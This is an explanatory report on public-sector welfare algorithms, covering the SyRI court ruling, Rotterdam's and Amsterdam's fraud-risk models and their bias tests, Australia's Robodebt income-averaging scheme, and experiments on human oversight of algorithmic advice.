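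Civil rights groups sued the government, and a trade union federation joined them. The court agreed with the government that fraud was serious enough to justify new technology, and it did not require proof in advance that SyRI worked. But it held that the law failed to strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI was operating.

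The court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. Officials did not have to tell people that a report about them existed. They had to announce each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask to see the register of reports, but few would think to ask unless they already suspected something. The government also kept the indicators and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour, so even someone who discovered a report could not argue that an indicator was unsound or that the program had added points by mistake. The government told the court that SyRI used a "simple decision tree", but gave it no means of verifying this.

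Analysts checked every hit before issuing a report, but the court found this human oversight insufficient because the analysts' method was secret too. It was also concerned that people the program did not flag had no way of knowing whether officials had handled their data properly.

The claimants argued that searching only in poor districts would turn up more irregularities there and so confirm the districts' bad reputation. The court found a risk that the SyRI program would link fraud to low income or a migrant background, but did not find that it had discriminated. It also found no way to tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

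SyRI's main fault was that the government kept its model secret. If the government's description was accurate, most people could have understood the decision tree once they saw it. The court did not order the government to publish the model. It also did not rule out risk profiles in general, so cities could still use their own models.

### Rotterdam's ranking of benefit recipients

Rotterdam used machine learning to rank people already receiving benefits by their estimated likelihood of committing fraud. The model based its estimates on their background, characteristics and behaviour, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* by the legal scholar Çapkurt (2025). The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published its examination of the model in March 2023. It found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, according to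 *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a later investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished. Çapkurt names young mothers as a group that the model marked as a fraud risk. Rotterdam admitted to journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups more often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

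Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that experts considered the model only marginally better than choosing recipients at random. Suppose 10% of recipients have received too much money. Checking 1,000 people at random would find about 100 overpaid recipients, and checking 1,000 chosen by a slightly better model might find 120. The model would still send investigators to 880 people who had done nothing wrong. Random checks would spread those visits across all recipients, whereas a model like Rotterdam's would concentrate them on mothers and people with poor Dutch. Finding 20 more cases hardly seems enough to justify that concentration.

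Random checks also show how common mistakes are among people whom a model ranks low. An advisory commission on this kind of profiling (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) included an alderman from another city and members from two ombudsmen's offices. It recommended combining several ways of selecting people, including random samples, so that investigators would not keep checking the same groups. It also concluded that Rotterdam's method, XGBoost, could not be explained well enough for this purpose. XGBoost adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so no single rule accounts for a person's score.

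Kersing's (2026) dissertation on Rotterdam's welfare services concludes that data-driven technologies there amplified inequality and that trust was eroding. Because the study is qualitative, it is better evidence of how recipients and staff experienced these systems than of how many people the systems harmed.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The benefits office had used a risk model, and staff who checked the high-scoring claims did not know why the model had selected them. Çapkurt reports that some staff later told investigators they may have searched the documents extra carefully for evidence to confirm the score.

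Amsterdam wanted to avoid these mistakes and improve its existing process. A caseworker read each new application and decided whether to send it to the investigations department, but more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Smart Check would take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and it forecast savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, because an error found before the first payment does not turn into a debt.

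The city chose an interpretable model called an explainable boosting machine. Broadly, it learns a separate score for each fact about an application and adds the scores, so an official can see how much each fact contributed. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's total assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. Smart Check flagged every application with a risk score above 0.56.

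The training data were weaker than the design. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which staff had labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers in the existing process flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice in the staff's judgements.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop it.

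### Conflicts between fairness measures

The city first tested the model in May 2022 by running it on almost a year of recent applications. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers' errors more often affected women and Dutch nationals.

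"More likely to be wrongly flagged" can mean several things. The first two columns of figures below show results for 1,000 applicants from each group, based on the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which the city flags 80 fewer non-Dutch applicants, 40 with sound applications and 40 with unsound ones.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch, 80 fewer flagged |
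|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 | 450 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% | 34.0% |

Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigation. The hypothetical change achieves this, with 137 in each group. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grows from about 6 percentage points to 9. Among people with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants also remain more likely to be investigated than Dutch applicants, at 34% against 26%.

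These measures conflict because the groups differ in how many applications warrant investigation. The published figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications did, and about 47% of the Dutch ones. For any group:

share of sound applications flagged = p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × c

Here p is the share of the group's applications that warrant investigation, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and c is the share of faulty applications that the model catches. If p differs between two groups but w and c are the same, the share of sound applications flagged must also differ, unless the model flags no sound applications. Lighthouse's stronger claim, that narrowing one gap always widens another, is wrong because a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. The estimate of p is uncertain because it depends on the staff's judgement of which applications were faulty.

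Amsterdam corrected the model by changing how much each training case counted. It gave less weight to faulty applications from non-Western applicants and more to their sound ones, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link the model had learned between faulty applications and facts more common among non-Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to the Pulitzer Center. However, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

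Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off. The city could test each combination, but the groups would become so small that it would struggle to tell bias from chance.

### The pilot

The city ran the corrected model on real applications between April and August 2023. It published an entry in its algorithm register and explained the pilot on the application form. Applicants could opt out, but none did. This may mean that they did not mind, or that people who urgently needed money were reluctant to refuse.

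According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee first checked whether a flag was justified, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision. To guard against automation bias, the city trained staff and gave the first employee a six-question checklist covering matters such as the applicant's income, assets and residence status. Çapkurt could not establish whether flagged applicants learned why the model had selected them. If they did not, the model's interpretable design helped officials more than applicants.

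Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. The pilot was supposed to reduce the number of people flagged, but Lighthouse found that it mostly increased investigations, while the chance that a flagged application needed one barely changed. But according to the city's account on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts may be based on counts from different stages, since employees with the checklist could drop a flagged case before a full investigation, but this does not settle which is right.

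The system probably flagged too many applicants because its cut-off suited the training cases, more than half of which had been worth investigating, and was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the cut-off.

The bias had reversed, which made it harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

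Some of the difference between men and women may have been due to chance. Suppose 200 of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women had applied. A 22% difference would then mean about 110 women and 90 men were wrongly flagged, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance nearly one time in five. The city's analysis of bias was inconclusive. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. This would have produced more data but also exposed more applicants to a system that might be discriminating against them.

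Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much was acceptable and how to reduce it. Her commission had approved the project, but her point is sound, and the city could not rule out discrimination by caseworkers with certainty either. Still, the alderman had no clear evidence that the program worked better than staff, so he had little reason to accept even a moderate risk.

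### What the recipients objected to

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, and the council remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It objected to bias, the use of personal data and the lack of democratic control. A better model could have addressed only some of these objections.

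The complaint about bias was partly technical. Members thought it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of risk, so the city removed age and reduced the number of facts in the model. A more accurate model, with better labels and a higher cut-off, could have addressed more of the complaint.

The council also called the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,582 applications would include about 47 cases of fraud. Even if Smart Check had caught all of them, about 361 of the 408 people it flagged would not have been committing fraud. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. Caseworkers already had to examine applicants' income, assets and housing, so the additional intrusion was smaller than the council suggested. But even a better model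 would have given every applicant a risk score, including the great majority who were not committing fraud.

Improving the model could not have met the demand for democratic control. The recipients influenced which facts the program used, but had no say in whether the city would use it. This was placation on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. Elected councillors had little more influence at first. They heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing the council instead of asking it to vote.

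The recipients also disagreed with the city about what the software was for. Anke van der Vliet, a longstanding member of the Participation Council, said members had wanted to know whether it would help them. They wanted the city to address its constant demands for paperwork, officials' distrust of them and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Officials had chosen the goal before they asked the people affected to comment on the details.

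De Koning doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" and members feared another scandal. That fear was reasonable after the childcare affair, and the pilot's results partly confirmed it. Benefit recipients outside the council also object to the use of AI in welfare decisions. In a study reported in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering them a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic rejection of the idea.

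### The defence of the attempt

People who worked on Smart Check argue that the city behaved as a responsible government should. De Koning says it set out to see whether the system would work, without assuming that it had to. The city tested for bias, ran a limited pilot, gave journalists the model and stopped when the results disappointed. It estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the forecast had been right, savings would have covered this in about three months. IJmker recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents.

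A more serious defence is that the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, says that returning to caseworkers was also a decision, although the city did not treat it as one. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. One answer is that caseworkers' differing prejudices may partly cancel out, whereas a model applies the same bias to everybody. But Amsterdam found a bias even when it measured its caseworkers as a group, so their prejudices had not fully cancelled out.

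Despite her objection, Van der Vliet agrees that the caseworkers' old process was discriminatory and adds that the Participation Council had always said so. The evidence of human bias may have been the project's strongest result, but the city has been slow to use it. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its welfare staff.

### After Smart Check

Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, not long after Smart Check ended. The municipality explained that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until it had a replacement, the city would consult organisations that represented recipients. The rules for the new Advisory Council bar former members of the Participation Council from joining (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). This excludes the recipients with the most experience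 of questioning a risk model, although a new body may benefit from new members, and there is no evidence that the city was punishing the former members for opposing Smart Check.

Risk profiling continues nationally. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that public bodies could use it without a specific law if they met five conditions, which include checking for discrimination, ensuring meaningful human involvement and telling the people concerned. The cabinet accepted this advice. Çapkurt argues that the authority overlooked the right to private life, the ground on which the Hague court stopped SyRI.

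Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser and a former fraud investigator, said in March 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city has not given up algorithms in general. In a letter from the last weeks of the Smart Check project, the executive argued that the city could not and should not do without them, citing uses such as checking parking payments and stepping in early when residents risk serious debt (Gemeente Amsterdam (2023)).

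Since July 2025 the city has used a program to help assess requests for municipal tax relief from residents with low incomes and few savings. According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, the program selects the requests that qualify, and an official makes the final decision. This is closer to de Zwart's suggestion than Smart Check was, although it helps only people who have already applied. Because the program selects requests to approve, its mistakes do not put anyone under suspicion of fraud, but they could still cost a poor household money if officials routinely refused the requests it did not select.

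## Australia's automated welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a fixed-rule program, known as Robodebt, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme was national, but it is relevant to city government because it could raise a debt before any official had looked at the case, whereas the Dutch systems only selected people for investigation. Its central calculation was a single division, which almost anyone could have checked.

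### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had long compared recipients' declared income with tax records. Each year it reviewed about 20,000 files with large differences and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay information. The department could raise a debt only after this process. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, describes the procedure in her overview for the Royal Commission into the scheme, the highest form of public inquiry. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview.

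Robodebt worked differently:

1. A program compared the pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared.
2. If the figures differed, the department wrote to the recipient and asked for an explanation online.
3. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the program spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year. This is income averaging.
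4. Wherever the average for a fortnight was more than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the program assumed an overpayment. The department demanded the total back and could add a 10% penalty.

After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year.

### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a café worker earns A$800 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit. She earns nothing in that time and truthfully declares nothing. Under simplified benefit rules, a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight and then loses 50 cents of benefit for every further dollar. The café reports paying her A$10,400 over the year. Divided by 26, that is A$400 a fortnight, so the program calculates an overpayment of:

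(400 − 100) × 0.5 = A$150 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights this comes to A$1,950, or A$2,145 with the penalty, though she owes nothing. If the café had given the exact dates of her job, the program would have put all her pay in the first half of the year and found no debt, but employers only had to give the tax year.

The annual figure is also consistent with people having broken the rules. Each person in the table earned A$10,400, received benefit only in the second half of the year and declared no income.

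| Actual earnings | True overpayment | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| A$800 a fortnight before going on benefit, then nothing | A$0 | A$1,950 |
| A$400 a fortnight all year | A$1,950 | A$1,950 |
| Nothing at first, then A$800 a fortnight while on benefit | A$4,550 | A$1,950 |

The program charges an honest person and two dishonest ones the same amount, which is less than half of what the worst offender owes. A mismatch in the records was a good reason to ask the café for its payroll, but it could not prove that anyone owed A$1,950.

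Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many benefit recipients do not have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in an Austaxpolicy article that students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide. A student who graduates in December and starts work in January spends half of Australia's July-to-June tax year studying and half earning a wage.

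### From the letter to the tribunal

The café worker's letter might arrive as much as five years later, or not at all. The department sent letters to the postal address or online government account it had on file, and many former recipients had moved or no longer checked the account. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letter to push people online. The letter read "You need to tell us", although the department was not using any of its legal powers to compel an answer.

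If she logged on, the form asked her to confirm the café's name and her earnings of A$10,400. Both were correct, so she might well confirm them. Nothing warned her that the program would then average the sum over the year. She needed old payslips to prevent this, but the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. The department had not tested the screens on users, and people often had trouble uploading documents. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

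Phoning did not help much, because compliance officers were told to send callers back to the website and struggled with the system themselves. The debt notice did not explain the calculation, so callers could not tell which figure to dispute. If a caller still did not pay, the department could take the money from their current benefit or tax refund, or pass the debt to a private collector. Markers on some vulnerable people's files should have excluded them or got them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that these markers often lapsed.

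She could also go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. Several of its members cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department obeyed the ruling in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, so the next applicant was unlikely to know about them. Terry Carney, a law professor who ruled against the government five times as a tribunal member, told the Royal Commission that he lost his post afterwards, according to The New Daily (2024).

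Robodebt moved the burden of proof from the department to the recipient at each stage. When a recipient did not answer, the old procedure still required an officer to get evidence from the employer, but Robodebt raised a debt without that step.

The harm was not only financial. By January 2017 the press had reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Nobody knows how many people paid debts they did not owe because they could not face disputing them.

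### The government's case for the scheme

Ministers argued that they had a duty to recover public money from people who had received too much. The department had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, far more than its officers could review by hand. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Officials also said that recipients could correct the figures and that the program averaged income only as a last resort.

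The first part of this case is reasonable. Some recipients had been overpaid, and reviewing only the 20,000 most promising files let others keep money they should have returned. But a mismatch did not always mean an overpayment, and the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money. The claim that averaging was a last resort is much weaker. The pilots had shown that most people would not respond, so the department could expect to use averaging in most cases, and it did.

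In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Scott Morrison also defends averaging as a longstanding practice. Morrison approved the proposal's development as social services minister and later became prime minister. Officers had averaged income before 2015, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real earnings.

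The savings never reached the forecast. The department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. In September 2019 the government announced that it had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million. It later refunded most of what it had recovered.

### Faults in the software, the law and the conduct of officials

The software had ordinary defects. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Better testing would have caught many of these errors, but it would not have helped the café worker, because a program without defects would still have divided A$10,400 by 26.

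Averaging was unlawful because the Social Security Act based benefit on a person's actual income in each fortnight. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. Parliament could in theory have changed the law, but the change would have had to apply retrospectively to benefits people had received years earlier. Even if averaging had been lawful, it would have charged the café worker for money she had never earned. The department also seems not to have considered its legal grounds for the 10% penalty, which was based on the assumption that the recipient had failed to report income.

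Officials kept the legal problem from people who could have stopped the scheme. In February 2015, a briefing to ministers said the scheme would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was necessary and did not mention averaging. Cabinet's spending committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal departments, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services gave him a new internal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials produced the 2014 warning and said the process had since changed to let recipients correct the figures, though that had always been part of the plan. The Ombudsman accepted the scheme in his report that April, and ministers then cited him whenever anyone questioned the scheme.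 In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

Investigators have disagreed about who was to blame. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found serious corrupt conduct by two. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and the former head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to investigators would be inadmissible at a criminal trial. It had at first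 declined to investigate any of the six. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the commission reversed this decision after hundreds of complaints and a finding that its commissioner had a conflict of interest.

Some staff objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Other employees said they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left.

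### Why a simple formula was hard to stop

Robodebt suggests that understandable software is not enough to keep a government accountable. Averaging did not have the opacity that Danaher warned threatens legitimacy, and people outside the government soon worked out what was wrong with it. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister explaining that averages gave false results. Whiteford gave a similar warning in 2017, and recalled in ANU Reporter that he had thought, "they can't possibly have done that". The department kept averaging for almost three more years.

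Secrecy was a greater obstacle to scrutiny than the system's complexity. Critics could explain the mistake in the arithmetic, but they could not see the 2014 legal advice or most of the tribunal's rulings. Recipients had even less information, because their notices left out the calculation, which was short enough to fit on one line. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that tribunals publish first-level decisions with important legal conclusions, and that departments make the rules of automated systems available to independent experts.

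Publication would have made the scheme harder to defend, but the department also had a financial reason to continue. A Senate committee observed that the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their income. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the official who stopped Smart Check had test results showing possible discrimination and had not promised large savings to a national budget.

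The removal of staff was only part of the problem. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which officers handled the cases but still relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when a recipient did not respond. An officer following that rule would have charged the café worker the same A$1,950. Automation made the error far more common. Human oversight could have prevented it only if officers had kept the time and authority to ask employers for evidence, and had used them.

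The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after recipients challenged it in court. In early 2019, a recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove the debt, so the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The department also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded that September that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. In November, the government settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to show that a debt existed. The minister announced that month that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

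### Refunds and compensation

In May 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the Royal Commission, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, gives slightly different totals and estimates that the scheme raised debts against about 433,000 people.

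The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Recipients shared about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Their lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed in 2024 after evidence of officials' misconduct emerged, and won a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The New Daily (2026) gives its full value as A$548.5 million, including up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

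People had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive any of this money (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). In September, Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026 to protect the payments from specified rules, such as income tests that could have cut recipients' benefits. About 125,000 people stand to benefit, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Exempting the payments from income tax requires separate legislation, which the government plans to introduce by mid-2027 (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). Gordon Legal expects to start paying people before the end of 2026. The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

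## Experiments on whether human reviewers keep control

The usual remedy for a scheme like Robodebt is to put an official back in charge of each decision. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress officials' freedom to depart from its advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All 41 depend on reviewers being able to tell when the software is wrong. The experiments give mixed evidence that they can, and the most encouraging results come from an office where reviewers could look up the facts themselves.

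### How to measure control

Reviewers who often overrule a program may be doing so in the wrong cases, so frequent overrides don't prove that they are in control. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser gave correct advice in 75% of trials, and participants overruled it in 30.5%. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so about two in three of their overrides were mistakes. Some European guidance warns that if officials agree with a program too often, their decisions should count as automated. On these figures, a rule that simply encouraged more overrides could make decisions worse.

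The experiment also varied how much detail and explanation people saw with the advice. The first two rows below give results for a plainer and a richer display. The other rows are calculated from those results, assuming that anyone who rejects incorrect advice then reaches the right answer.

| | Plainer display | Richer display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
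| Right decisions if 75% of advice is correct | 62% | 67% |
| Right decisions if 25% of advice is correct | 50% | 46% |

The richer display made people more willing to accept advice of either kind. That helps if the program is usually right but does harm if it is usually wrong, which is the case the reviewer is supposed to guard against.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the findings on explanations as conflicting, but cites several studies in which people relied less on bad advice when they could see how uncertain the model was. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Amsterdam's choice of an interpretable model for Smart Check therefore did not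 guarantee that its staff would catch the model's mistakes.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

People may accept bad advice because it comes from a machine, which is called automation bias. They may also follow advice mainly when it fits their existing beliefs, for instance about a social group, which is called selective adherence. The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands.

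In the first experiment, 605 participants saw a prediction of how well teachers would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who were told it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

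The third experiment tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the second experiment also had different participants, so training or professional habits might also explain the result. The comparison with a human expert shows only whether people trust machines more than experts, and they could still trust both too much.

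*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on professionals who received discriminatory advice. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed addition and play a game about repaying a loan. They used the results to train programs to predict who would do well. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans more mildly, while the "fair" programs left both out.

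The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had a fair program and a third had a generic one. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had performed well. Those with a generic program knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning did not make them less likely to follow the advice. The program's influence was weak in both groups. Even when it rated two applicants far apart, the professionals chose the better-rated one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either program every time. Even so, the programs changed the overall pattern of choices. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, but this preference disappeared with a fair program and became a preference for men with a generic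 one. The generic programs also led to discrimination against Italians.

Professionals' own preferences affected their choices to about the same degree in all three groups. The programs therefore did not amplify people's prejudices, although selective adherence might have had that effect. Human review did not remove the programs' prejudices either, and EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The pay scheme may have contributed to this result, because the generic programs predicted performance more accurately and people therefore earned more by following them. A welfare office that tells its staff to put equal treatment first would give them different incentives.

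Officials outside the laboratory have both trusted software too much and departed from its advice in ways that increased racial inequality. Green cites research on London police, who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. He also cites studies of American judges, who often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

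### Child-welfare screeners with the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to see what trained staff did with wrong scores in real cases. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the program labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program displayed some scores that were too low and others that were too high.

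*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores the program displayed with the scores it should have shown. The study covered 11,802 cases from before and after the program was introduced. Staff paid attention to the program. They investigated about 45% of all cases in both periods, but the share they investigated among cases with the highest correct scores rose from 58% to 71%.

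Staff also corrected many of the program's errors. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. These acceptance rates matter because a "correct" score was only the score the program was meant to produce, and could still have been wrong about the child.

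Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it, so they resisted some wrong labels even though this meant going to a supervisor. But 57% is well above the usual rate of 45%, so the label may have led staff to investigate some families they otherwise would not have. Unlike the studies of judges, this one found no sign that overrides made racial disparities worse.

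The screeners probably found these errors easier to catch because they could check the data against the family's file. If the program had counted a family's previous contacts with the agency as zero, staff could open the file and see them. Checking the file would not reveal that a model with correct data gives poverty too much weight. In Rotterdam, a caseworker could have confirmed every detail about a young mother and still not noticed that the model was ranking young mothers too high. The Allegheny results are therefore good evidence that reviewers can catch wrong data, but much weaker evidence that they can catch a biased model.

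### Caseworkers and adjudicators with language models

A language model can give a reviewer an answer with reasons that sound right, rather than the single number a risk score provides. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects caseworkers who help people claim benefits. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult multiple-choice questions each about food assistance. A control group of 31 answered without suggestions, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written correct and incorrect suggestions in advance so they could control how accurate each person's chatbot was.

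| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the low-quality chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but an incorrect suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two thirds on the questions that the control group found easiest. Many of them would have known the answer without a suggestion.

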